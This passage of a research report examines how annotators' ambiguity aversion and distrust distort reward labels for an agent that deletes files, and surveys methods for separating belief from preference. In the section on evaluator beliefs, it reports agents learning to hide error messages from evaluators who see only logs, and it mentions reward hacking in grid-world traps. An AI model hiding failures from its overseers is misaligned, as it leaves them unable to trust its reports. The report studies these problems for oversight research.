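We can reasonably assume that people like saving time and keeping their files, which rules out absurd explanations of the labels, such as annotators wanting to waste a user's time. This makes the theorem less worrying for preference labels, but all four explanations in the table are consistent with the assumption. The developer also has to decide whether to treat ambiguity aversion as a preference to respect, and put it in the reward function, or as a mistake to correct, and put it in the planner. Economists disagree about this, and the developer can't resolve the question from labels.

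### What the wrong explanation costs

Suppose a maxmin annotator thinks the failure rate could be anything from 0 to 15%, and the reward model stores their value of 0.25 as the reward for deletion, next to 0.6 for asking. Later testing shows that the agent fails 5% of the time. The annotator would now value deletion at 0.75 and prefer it to asking. But the stored reward is still 0.25, so a system trained on it keeps asking. By the annotator's standards, it wastes 0.15 hours each time, or 150 hours over 1,000 cases. If engineers then improve the agent until it fails only 1% of the time, the waste grows to 350 hours.

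The annotator's score was reasonable given what they knew at the time. If testing had found a failure rate of 12%, asking would still have been better, so the stored score does harm only when the true rate is below 8%. Adding the measured rate to the reward model's input wouldn't be enough to fix the problem, because none of the training labels showed how a known rate should change the score.

A developer who understood this might replace the 0.25 with 0.75. That would be a mistake if the annotator had believed the rate was 5% all along and objected to unauthorized deletion as strongly as to losing half an hour. For this annotator, deletion is still worth only 0.25 hours after the test. A system that deletes would leave them 0.35 hours worse off per case than one that asks, more than twice the loss from the first error. The loss is the same for an annotator who thinks losing a file is as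 bad as losing 14 hours.

Let d be the probability that the low score reflects real dislike. With these numbers, correcting the score risks an average loss of 0.35d, and leaving it alone risks 0.15(1 − d). The developer should therefore correct the score only if d is below 30%, meaning they are more than 70% confident that ignorance explains the labels.

### Supplying the evaluator's beliefs

If a developer already knows what annotators believe, the labels can be used to work out what they value. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze this approach for evaluators who see only part of what an AI does. The evaluator sees an observation o, such as a log file, and gives a probability B(s | o) to each full sequence of events s that could lie behind it. If G(s) is the total reward of that sequence, the evaluator values the observation at

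E[G | o] = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

and compares two observations with the Bradley–Terry formula, using these averages as the rewards.

Standard training ignores evaluators' beliefs and treats the label as a judgment of what happened. Lang and colleagues give two examples of what can go wrong. In the first, an agent installing graphics software can hide error messages. If evaluators who see a clean log don't suspect a hidden failure, the agent learns to hide errors. In the second, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which evaluators find tedious to read. If they are too skeptical of a silent log, the agent learns to turn on detailed logging. An ambiguity-averse evaluator could have the same effect as a skeptical one, since both give a silent log a low value.

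Knowing the evaluator's beliefs exactly still may not reveal the rewards. Lang and colleagues prove that an alternative G̃ fits unlimited labels as well as the true G does if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c doesn't matter because it raises every reward equally. The set im Γ contains every total that some assignment of rewards to situations could produce, and ker B contains every change that averages to zero under the annotator's beliefs for each observation. Suppose the annotator believes that 5% of deletions remove a needed file. Raising the value of a harmless deletion from 1 to 2 and lowering that of a harmful one from −4 to −23 leaves the average at 0.75, so no label changes. But if the failure rate is actually 10%, deletion is worth 0.50 with the original values and −0.50 with the altered ones.

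Lang and colleagues call this set of undetectable changes "the ambiguity," but in this report the word means a person's uncertainty about probabilities. In the deletion example, the labels would fit both sets of values even if the annotator were certain that the rate is 5%.

The researchers tested the approach on four versions of the installation examples, with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew. Standard training never produced the best behavior. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs produced it in three versions, but in one of these the labels allowed more than one answer and the researchers attributed the success to luck. In the fourth version, the agent still hid its errors. These are small demonstrations, and with real annotators the hardest part would be finding out what they believe.

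### Believed features

People rarely form a probability for every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes beliefs in terms of features, general properties that an evaluator cares about. In an early experiment that the paper mentions, evaluators watched a simulated robot hand on video and sometimes rewarded it because they thought it had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew about this mistake could credit the reward to grasping, which is what the evaluators wanted.

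In their model, what actually happened, ξ, has a true strength λ(ξ) for each feature ω, and the evaluator believes that observation o has strengths ε(o). With R(ω) as the value of a feature,

True value of ξ = Σ λ_ω(ξ) × R(ω)

Evaluator's score for o = Σ ε_ω(o) × R(ω)

Lang and colleagues' earlier model is a special case. The main results assume evaluators give numerical scores, although an appendix covers some kinds of comparison.

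The disk-space example could use three features:

| What the annotator sees | Hours saved | Needed files lost | Deletions without permission | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Deletion, believed failure rate 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Deletion, believed failure rate 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | −0.50 |

The scores come from an annotator who values a saved hour at 1, a lost file at −4 and an unauthorized deletion at −0.5. With only the first two rows, a developer couldn't distinguish this annotator from one who doesn't object to unauthorized deletion but values a lost file at −14. The third row distinguishes them, since the second annotator would score it −2.

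Lang and Forré describe the undetectable changes in value as Λ(ker(E) ∩ V). V is the set of feature values that the developer considers possible, E turns feature values into the evaluator's scores, and Λ turns them into the true values of what happens. The model is "complete" if every change in feature values that leaves all the scores the same also leaves all the true values the same. This holds whenever the features of everything that can really happen are weighted sums of the features that evaluators believe they see. Here, a harmless deletion has the features 1, 0 and 1, which equal 4/3 of the second row minus 1/3 of the third. Its value must be 4/3 × 0.25 + 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.50, even though the annotator never saw a deletion that they knew was harmless.

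Completeness guarantees a unique answer, but that answer is right only if the model of the evaluator is right. A maxmin annotator might have no objection to unauthorized deletion but a range of possible failure rates that always extends 10 percentage points above the average. They would score a deletion as if the failure rate were 15% when the average is 5%, and 30% when it is 20%. Their scores for the two deletions would be 0.25 and −0.50, the same as in the table. A developer who supplied the correct average beliefs would conclude that this annotator has an objection to unauthorized deletion equivalent to half an hour, and would keep penalizing deletion after the failure rate was known.

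The method of Lang and colleagues fails in a similar way. With a belief of 5%, a score of 0.25, and a harmless deletion assumed to be worth 1, it would estimate the loss from a deleted file at 14 hours instead of 4. Both methods value an observation by averaging over the evaluator's beliefs, so neither has a term for the evaluator's attitude toward unknown odds. Entering 15% as the belief would correct the estimate, but the same annotator would act as if the failure rate were zero if offered a prize for the agent's failure. As with Ellsberg's choices, no single probability fits both.

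A developer could try adding the width of the annotator's range as another believed feature, one that lowers scores but doesn't affect the value of what really happens. This would require transcripts in which the width varied independently of the other features. In the example, the range extended the same distance above the average for both deletions, so its effect looked the same as an objection to deletion.

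Lang and Forré's work is theoretical. They recognize that nobody can list an evaluator's exact features and beliefs, but they show that a broader model can replace the true model of the evaluator if it is complete and can represent the same values and scores. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models.

### Inferring probabilities from cautious choices

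Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning approaches the problem from the other side. In its simplest form, it takes the costs as known and infers which probabilities would explain a person's caution. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, introduced the method, and Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, extended it. Both assume that a person judges an action with uncertain cost Z by its worst average cost over a set C of probability distributions:

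ρ(Z) = max over P in C of E_P[Z]

This is maxmin expected utility written in terms of costs. The goal is to find C.

The method starts with every possible distribution and removes those that conflict with what the person does. Suppose the developer knows that losing a file wastes 4 hours. If an annotator prefers deletion to asking, then 1 − 5q must be at least 0.6 for every failure rate q in the annotator's set, so the developer can remove every rate above 8%. If the annotator also prefers deletion when losing a file would waste 9 hours, the developer can remove every rate above 4%. In the 4-hour case, a label in favor of asking shows only that the set contains at least one rate of 8% or more, so it doesn't rule out any rate by itself.

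Drivers choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to brake, so each choice can be more informative. The algorithm considers every probability distribution under which the chosen action could have been the best one, and finds the action's highest average loss among them. It then discards every distribution that gives the action a higher average loss. Singh and colleagues prove that with enough error-free choices and a suitable loss function, the remaining set of distributions predicts the person's actions exactly. The proof doesn't guarantee that it is the person's true set.

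Majumdar and colleagues warn that the algorithm can't restore probabilities it has removed. If an annotator approved several deletions, then saw one destroy a file and became cautious, the algorithm would already have removed the high failure probabilities that explain the new caution.

### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on ten people in a simple driving game. Participants used a joystick to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds the car randomly chose one of five movements. Participants weren't told the probabilities, but they had a practice round. Some pulled back before each new movement in case the car slowed down, while others stayed close throughout.

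The researchers in this experiment didn't know the costs in advance, so they estimated them from the moments just after the leading car had chosen its movement, when the driver was no longer uncertain about it. They then inferred the set of probabilities from how drivers prepared for the next movement. With one minute of training data per person, the method predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral model for 8 of the 10 drivers, by as much as 30%. For one of the other two, its error was about twice as large, and the inferred set contained almost every possible probability.

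Singh and colleagues repeated the test with ten people in a more realistic simulator, with a steering wheel and pedals. This time they estimated the costs and the set of probabilities together. The new model predicted following distance better than the risk-neutral one for every driver, by 3% to 22%. The improvement was largest for a driver who usually stayed about six car lengths behind. The model inferred that this person put the chance of the leading car braking at roughly 50% to 85%, although the true figure was 30%.

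After a minute or so of practice, the driver might have expected the car to brake that often, or might have had a fairly accurate idea of the odds and prepared for the worst. Better predictions don't show which explanation is right, because the risk-neutral model assumed that drivers knew the true probabilities. A model of someone with mistaken beliefs and no aversion to ambiguity might have predicted the driving just as well, but neither experiment included one.

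Ordinary risk aversion can produce the same set. Suppose an annotator knows that the failure rate is exactly 5% but cares only about the worst third of cases. All the failures fall in that third, so they make up 15% of it, and the annotator values deletion at 0.25 hours. The method would infer a set of failure rates from 0 to 15%, as it would for a maxmin annotator who doesn't know the rate. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that either description could fit their drivers, who weren't told the odds but had some chance to learn them. A developer would need to distinguish the two because publishing the rate would change only the maxmin annotator's label.

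Both papers also have a version for single decisions with unknown costs. It replaces each product of a probability and a cost weight with a single variable, which is enough to predict what the person will do. Separating the probability from the cost weight afterwards is harder. In the disk-space example, a 15% chance of falling 5 hours short of the best result and a 5% chance of falling 15 hours short have the same product, 0.75 hours. Singh and colleagues give an approximate method for separating them but say it may not recover either one exactly.

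*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) addresses how much data is needed. Many observed choices rule out only probabilities that earlier choices had already ruled out, so the paper's algorithm creates situations likely to test a different part of the set of probabilities. This made learning faster and more consistent. The single-decision version again assumes that costs are known.

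One explanation of Ellsberg's result is that people consider every mix of balls in the unknown urn possible and value a bet by its worst case, which makes a bet on that urn worth nothing. This implies far more ambiguity aversion than most experiments find, and a much narrower range of mixes would also explain the result.

### When uncertainty reveals preferences

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that uncertainty about outcomes can make preferences easier to learn. One of their examples is a government deciding whether to quarantine a traveler. If a perfect test shows that the traveler is healthy, everyone would make the same decision, so the choice would reveal nothing about how they weigh freedom against public health. If the traveler has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on that trade-off.

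Laidlaw and Russell consider decisions between two options, either of which could be a mistake. They describe the decision maker's preferences by one number, c, the share of the two mistakes' combined loss that comes from acting unnecessarily. In the disk-space example, asking about junk files wastes 0.4 hours, and deleting a needed file is 4.6 hours worse than asking, so c = 0.4 / (0.4 + 4.6) = 0.08. The annotator switches from deletion to asking when the failure rate reaches c. An observer who sees where the switch happens can therefore work out how bad the annotator thinks it is to lose a file.

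To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error no greater than δ, it is enough to observe

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common cases near the switching point are. If the failure rates are spread evenly from 0 to 20%, p_c is 5, and 74 labels are enough to find the switching point to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. If every case has a failure rate of 5%, the labels show only whether the switching point is above or below 5%, however many there are. And if annotators always know for certain whether someone needs the files, no method can reliably recover c.

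This is consistent with the first driving experiment, which estimated costs from moments without uncertainty. Drivers were constantly trading distance against smoothness, so their choices showed how much each mattered to them. A yes-or-no decision with an obvious answer doesn't involve that kind of trade-off.

The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the decision maker and the learning algorithm both know the true probabilities and that the decision maker minimizes average loss. Laidlaw and Russell relax part of this by allowing people to ignore some of the evidence, as long as they make the best use of the evidence they consider. For example, a doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. Laidlaw and Russell leave other departures from the standard theory, including those described by prospect theory, for later work.

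Annotators who don't know the failure rates can break these assumptions in two ways. One annotator might believe that every agent fails twice as often as it really does. Another might have accurate beliefs on average but act as if the rate were 4 percentage points higher because the true rate is uncertain. Both would switch from deletion to asking at a true rate of 4% instead of 8%. The algorithm would estimate that each of them considers a lost file as bad as losing 9 hours, when both consider it as bad as losing 4. More labels would make the 9-hour estimate more precise without correcting it.

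## Collecting labels that separate distrust from dislike

To find out why an annotator prefers asking, a developer has to change what the annotator knows and see whether the label changes. The procedure described here is a proposal for doing that in the disk-space example. It combines techniques, such as stating or withholding the odds and matching events to known chances, that researchers have tested separately and mostly on people who were not annotators.

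### Three questions about one deletion

The annotator compares asking with deleting three times, on similar tasks. The first time, they learn nothing about the agent's failure rate. The second time, they read that the agent removed a needed file in 5% of its tested deletions. The third time, they read that every team has confirmed it doesn't need these particular files, so deleting them can't do harm. The comparison without a rate has to come first, because an annotator who has read "5%" can't forget it. The statements also have to be true, so the developer needs an agent with a measured rate of about 5%.

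Unless the table says otherwise, each annotator expects a 5% failure rate and counts a lost file as 4 hours.

| Annotator | Rate unknown | Rate stated as 5% | Failure impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the influences below | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| Distrust: expects a 15% failure rate | Ask | Delete | Delete |
| Ambiguity aversion: expects 5% but acts on 15% | Ask | Delete | Delete |
| High failure cost: counts a lost file as 14 hours | Ask | Ask | Delete |
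| Strong risk aversion: u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/2) | Ask | Ask | Delete |
| Objection to unauthorized deletion worth 0.5 hours | Ask | Ask | Ask |

The third question separates annotators who find a 5% chance of failure too high from the one who objects to the act itself. That annotator never switches, because they value even a harmless deletion at only 0.5 hours and asking at 0.6.

A second motive can go undetected in an annotator's three answers. An annotator who always prefers asking because of the objection may also distrust the agent, but the distrust can't change any of the labels. A weaker objection, worth 0.3 hours, would look like a high failure cost, since deletion would be worth 0.45 hours at a 5% failure rate and 0.70 hours when failure is impossible. The developer can measure the objection by keeping failure impossible and raising the time that asking saves. An annotator with no objection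 prefers deletion until asking saves a full hour, while one with the 0.3-hour objection switches when asking saves 0.7 hours.

### What a switching point reveals

More questions with stated rates show where an annotator switches from deletion to asking. If L is the number of hours they count for a lost file, the two actions are equally good when 1 − p(1 + L) = 0.6, or

p = 0.4 / (1 + L)

Someone who counts a lost file as 4 hours switches at 8%, and someone who counts it as 9 hours switches at 4%. The developer can find an annotator's switching point by starting with a range of 0 to 20% and halving it with each question. Four questions narrow the range to 1.25 percentage points. An annotator who approves deletion at 3.75% but not at 5% counts a lost file as between 7 and about 9.7 hours.

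That estimate assumes the annotator has no objection to the act itself. With an objection worth d hours, the switching point is (0.4 − d) / (1 + L), so an annotator who counts the file as 4 hours and has a 0.2-hour objection also switches at 4%. The developer therefore needs to measure d separately, in a case where the act cannot fail.

Risk aversion also lowers the switching point. The strongly risk-averse annotator in the table switches at about 2%, and so would a risk-neutral annotator who considered a lost file as bad as about 19 wasted hours. To tell them apart, the developer could ask which is worse, a disk fault that destroys the file or an agent that wastes a given number of hours, and vary the hours. Both outcomes are certain and no agent deletes anything, so neither risk attitude nor the objection affects the answer. The risk-averse annotator finds the two equally bad at 4 hours,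 and the risk-neutral one at about 19.

### Telling distrust from ambiguity aversion

The distrustful and the ambiguity-averse annotators give the same three labels, so the developer also needs bets. Both annotators would treat a bet on a harmless deletion like a known 85% chance of winning. A bet on a harmful deletion separates them, just as the second urn choice does in Ellsberg's example. The distrustful annotator treats it like a known 15% chance. A maxmin annotator who thinks the rate of harmful deletions could be anything from 0 to 15% judges this bet by its worst case, a rate of zero, so won't give up any known chance of winning for it.

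With three possible outcomes instead of two, matching probabilities recover the annotator's belief even when the annotator is a-insensitive. Measuring them takes about 24 choices, so it is practical only for a subsample of annotators and agents.

### A joint model

A statistical model can combine the labels and the bets. For annotator i,

P(asking preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_i[0.6 − V]))

V = 1 − d_i − q(1 + L_i)

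q = p + a_i × s

The objection d_i and the loss from a failure L_i stay the same in all three conditions. The believed failure rate p and the spread s, which is the standard deviation of the failure rates the annotator considers possible, depend on what the annotator knows. The ambiguity parameter a_i determines how far the spread raises q, the rate they act on, and is zero for someone who is neutral toward ambiguity. This version leaves out risk aversion. Including it would mean replacing hours with utilities.

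When failure is impossible, q is zero, so the labels measure d. When the developer states the failure rate, s is zero, so the labels can be used to estimate L. Once d and L are known, the labels collected with the rate unknown give q, and the bets give p. If q is 15%, p is 5% and the annotator's own interval implies a spread of 5 percentage points, then a is 2, because q exceeds p by twice the spread.

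If nobody measures the spread, only the product of a and s is identifiable. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a similar result for annotators with limited attention. In Xing's model, the log odds of a label equal a default tendency plus attention times the reward difference. Only that total can be estimated from the labels, because a large difference that annotators barely notice can produce the same labels as a small one that they notice easily.

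There is also some theoretical support for fitting values and beliefs together, because Lang and Forré extend their completeness result from scores to comparisons.

Annotators also differ in how consistently they choose, which β_i represents. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates rewards together with a scale of this kind, which can vary with an annotator's background. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time. Part of the scale has to be known in advance, because otherwise a larger scale with smaller rewards would fit equally well. In the disk-space example, the stated savings in hours provide that known part.

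A scale can't replace an ambiguity parameter, though, because it multiplies every reward difference by the same factor. It can describe an annotator who is careless or even tends to pick the worse answer, but not one who chooses carefully and marks down only the actions with unknown odds.

One round of bets measures a person's aversion poorly. If only about a quarter of the variation in scores persists over time, as in the Dutch panel, the developer should estimate about 0.10 for someone who scores 0.25 in a group that averages 0.05. For annotators who took no bets, the developer has only the group average. Using that average might correct the labels as a whole but still be wrong for many individuals.

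### Where the model could fail

Annotators may not believe the stated rate, because developers have an interest in reporting a low one and agents may behave differently outside tests. Someone who expected a 15% failure rate and moves only halfway to the stated 5% ends up at 10%, values deletion at 0.50 hours and still prefers asking. The procedure would wrongly attribute this preference to how bad the annotator considers a failure, rather than to distrust. Asking another matching question after the annotator has read the rate would reveal the distrust, because someone who believes the 5% should treat a bet on a harmless deletion like a bet with a known 95% chance of winning.

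The failure cost and the objection may also change from one question to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. Reading that 5% of deletions destroyed a needed file could also make the loss more vivid and raise L. The developer could tell half of the annotators that 95% of deletions were harmless and compare the groups. Repeating a few comparisons word for word would show how much labels vary when nothing has changed.

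The bets pay the annotator a prize, while a bad deletion destroys a stranger's work, so the aversion measured by the bets may not apply to the labels. A safer design uses the bets only to measure beliefs and estimates the aversion parameter *a* from the labels. That estimate would also include the effect of anything else that matters only when the failure rate is unknown, such as a suspicion that the developer is hiding it.

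A single ambiguity aversion score per person also doesn't account for mood. Tak and colleagues cite evidence that sadness reduces people's ambiguity aversion. When they tried to induce sadness in the language model Qwen3, one method raised its ambiguity aversion and another lowered it. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that AI judges respond as people do.

A single parameter can't capture both ambiguity aversion and a-insensitivity. The two have opposite effects when an agent usually fails, so having annotators judge some unreliable agents would show whether the model needs a second parameter.

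### Cheaper questions

Most developers won't run the whole procedure on every task. The easiest change is to let annotators say they can't tell. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave annotators four choices: A is better, B is better, tie, or "both bad / cannot judge." The tie option is useful because, as Xing points out, when votes split evenly, the two answers may be close in value or may differ greatly in a way that annotators can't easily detect.

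The fourth choice combines dislike of both actions with being unable to judge them, which a developer of agents would want to record separately. Even with separate options, an ambiguity-averse annotator may never choose "cannot tell," because they know they prefer the action with known odds. Discarding the "cannot tell" answers would also remove many of the cases where the odds are least clear.

Response times might help separate distrust from dislike without adding work for annotators. Xing analyzed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. Response times revealed more, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But a slow answer shows only that the choice was hard, possibly for reasons other than unknown odds.

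Separate ratings of likelihood and severity provide more information because they directly measure two of the quantities that a preference label combines. An annotator could estimate how often the deletion would remove a needed file, then how many hours that would cost. If they answer 5% and 4 hours but still prefer asking, deletion is worth 0.75 hours by their own estimates, so at least 0.15 hours of their preference for asking must come from something else. That could be ambiguity aversion, risk aversion or an objection to the act. The method relies on people reporting their average estimate, but many give the most likely value instead.

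Developers could instead show test results with every transcript. This removes much of the ambiguity, so the labels reflect how annotators respond to known failure rates. Dandekar and colleagues warn that this works only if annotators can make sense of the information. Examples of the agent's behavior are easier to follow but less informative about rare failures. Test results also go out of date, because training on the labels changes the agent.

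Single ratings avoid the side-by-side contrast that tends to bring out ambiguity aversion, but they are less consistent. In the PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the median annotator gave clearly conflicting scores to 56% of the similar pairs they had rated. People also sometimes prefer one option in a direct choice but give the other a higher score, so switching methods could change the ranking for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

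Asking annotators afterwards why they chose an action is less promising. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when researchers had swapped their recorded preferences. Annotators who don't notice a swap may explain a choice they never made. The paper suggests having people state their criteria before they commit to a choice. For a deletion, that would mean recording the likelihood and severity ratings first.

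### Reward models that report uncertainty

Another approach leaves the questions alone and trains a reward model to report how uncertain each score is. A Gaussian reward model gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. The probability that annotators prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ[(r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't fix the scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this by adding two rough labels, or anchors, for individual responses: whether the response clears a low threshold τ₁ and whether it clears a high one τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores of the two probabilities, then

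s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and deletion exceeds the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time. Its mean is then 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.5. If asking exceeds them 98% and 2% of the time, its mean is also 0.5, but its standard deviation is only about 0.24. Comparing deletion with asking would produce an even split, which would not reveal the difference in spread.

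Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. When trained on one of them, MultiPref, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model had 71.7% accuracy on the RewardBench test, a Gaussian model without anchors had 73.2%, and models with anchors had up to 82.1%. On a second test, PPE-P, the Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref scored 59.3%, higher than anchored versions that scored 56.3% and 58.2%. Marking down responses with a high standard deviation helped the anchored model pick better answers from a set, as judged by a separate reward model.

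The anchor labels came from other reward models and AI judges, not from people. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about answer quality already present in those systems rather than from a better account of human disagreement.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers an action's score when its value is uncertain. With Singha's main settings, the formula is

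J = μ / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

where μ is the estimated value, σ_m is the disagreement among five estimates by the agent and σ_h is the disagreement among three simulated annotators. Agents had to cross a grid containing traps that paid a tempting reward but were bad by the true standard. On the largest grid, discounting reduced trap visits by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. On the smallest, visits fell from 16.2 to 9 with annotator disagreement alone, to 4 with the agent's own uncertainty alone, and to about zero with both.

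Singha programmed one of the annotators to give much noisier ratings at the traps, so disagreement marked the places to avoid, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. The agent may also have become too cautious. On the smallest grid its average true return was −4.0, which is better than the baseline's −19.8 but equal to the penalty for wandering through all 40 steps without reaching the goal. The formula also makes a harmful action look better when it is uncertain, because dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero.

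Neither method measures the ambiguity an individual annotator feels. If 100 annotators all think the failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 15% and all plan for the worst, each values deletion at 0.25 hours, so they agree completely despite feeling a great deal of ambiguity. Annotators can also disagree sharply without being unsure. If half are certain that the rate is zero and half are certain that it is 20%, their values are 1 and 0 hours.

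Lowering a score because annotators disagree can count ambiguity aversion twice. Suppose all annotators expect a 5% failure rate, but half of them value deletion at 0.75 hours and the other half, who are ambiguity-averse, value it at 0.25. The mean, 0.50, already includes the averse half's caution. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the score to 0.25, the score it would have if every annotator were ambiguity-averse.

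Uncertainty about the reward estimate is another, separate kind of uncertainty. Liu, Lu and Sun account for it by choosing the answer whose confidence interval has the highest lower end. Their penalty for uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of labels, so four times as many labels cut it in half. But more labels only improve the estimate of what annotators prefer, so the penalty could nearly vanish even if nobody had checked any deletions.

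### Whether training should keep the penalty

A developer who isolates the part of a low score that comes from ambiguity aversion still has to decide what to do with it. One argument for removing it is that testing can reduce ignorance about how often the AI fails, but a penalty stored in the reward model would remain.

The opposing argument is that people want caution toward actions whose failure rates nobody has measured. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses a similar question, whether an agent acting for risk-averse users should be risk averse too. The paper says the answer is unclear and depends partly on the relationship between the agent and its user, though matching the user's risk aversion seems natural. The question is at least as open for ambiguity aversion, since economists still dispute whether ambiguity aversion is rational.

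The answer also depends on why a developer consults annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to judge. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave.

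If annotators only extend the developer's judgment, a developer who knows the failure rate can remove the penalty, because the developer wouldn't have applied it. The developer can also remove it if the labels are evidence of whether deletion works. If the labels are evidence of what the community wants, the penalty is part of the finding. If annotators have authority, removing the penalty overrules them. Coyne thinks annotators have this authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by them, so being paid to label isn't enough.

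Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into parts and treating each according to the role that suits it. For agents, this could mean asking some annotators how likely a deletion is to go wrong, and asking a representative group whether an agent should delete files when nobody has measured its failure rate. With the second question, the developer asks about the penalty openly instead of inferring people's wishes from labels they gave for other reasons.

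The two sides disagree much less once they specify what is known when the agent acts. While the failure rate is unmeasured, the agent is in the situation the annotators judged, so their caution applies. Once reliable tests have measured the rate, the agent is in a situation they haven't judged, and their answers to the questions that stated a failure rate are a better guide.

### A penalty that shrinks with evidence

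A reward model could respect both points by storing the penalty as a separate term:

Score = 1 − d − (1 + L) × (p + a × s)

The values of d, L and a come from the annotators' answers, and the developer updates p and s as test results come in. For example, suppose an annotator has a = 2, has no objection, and counts a failure as a loss of 4 hours. The estimated failure rate starts at 5%, with a spread of 5 percentage points, and 5% of the deletions tested after that go wrong.

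| Deletions checked | Needed files lost | Spread (percentage points) | Score for deletion | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.25 | Ask |
| 100 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.55 | Ask |
| 200 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.60 | Delete, narrowly |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.7 | 0.68 | Delete |

Bayes' rule gives the spread, using a beta distribution for the failure rate. The score approaches 0.75, its value when the failure rate is known to be 5%, without any new labels. If 120 of the 1,000 deletions had gone wrong, the spread would still have shrunk to about 1 point, but the estimated rate would have risen to about 12% and the score would have been only 0.30. The agent would keep asking, and the test results would justify it. An objection to unauthorized deletion would also remain, because testing doesn't change d.

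The developer now controls the spread and has a commercial reason to lower it, which would make the agent less cautious. Tests on tidy build caches may be a poor guide to how the agent handles a user's family photos, so the spread should rise again when the agent meets a new kind of file or the developer releases a new version. Even a thousand tests may not justify a spread near zero if the agent could behave differently after testing.
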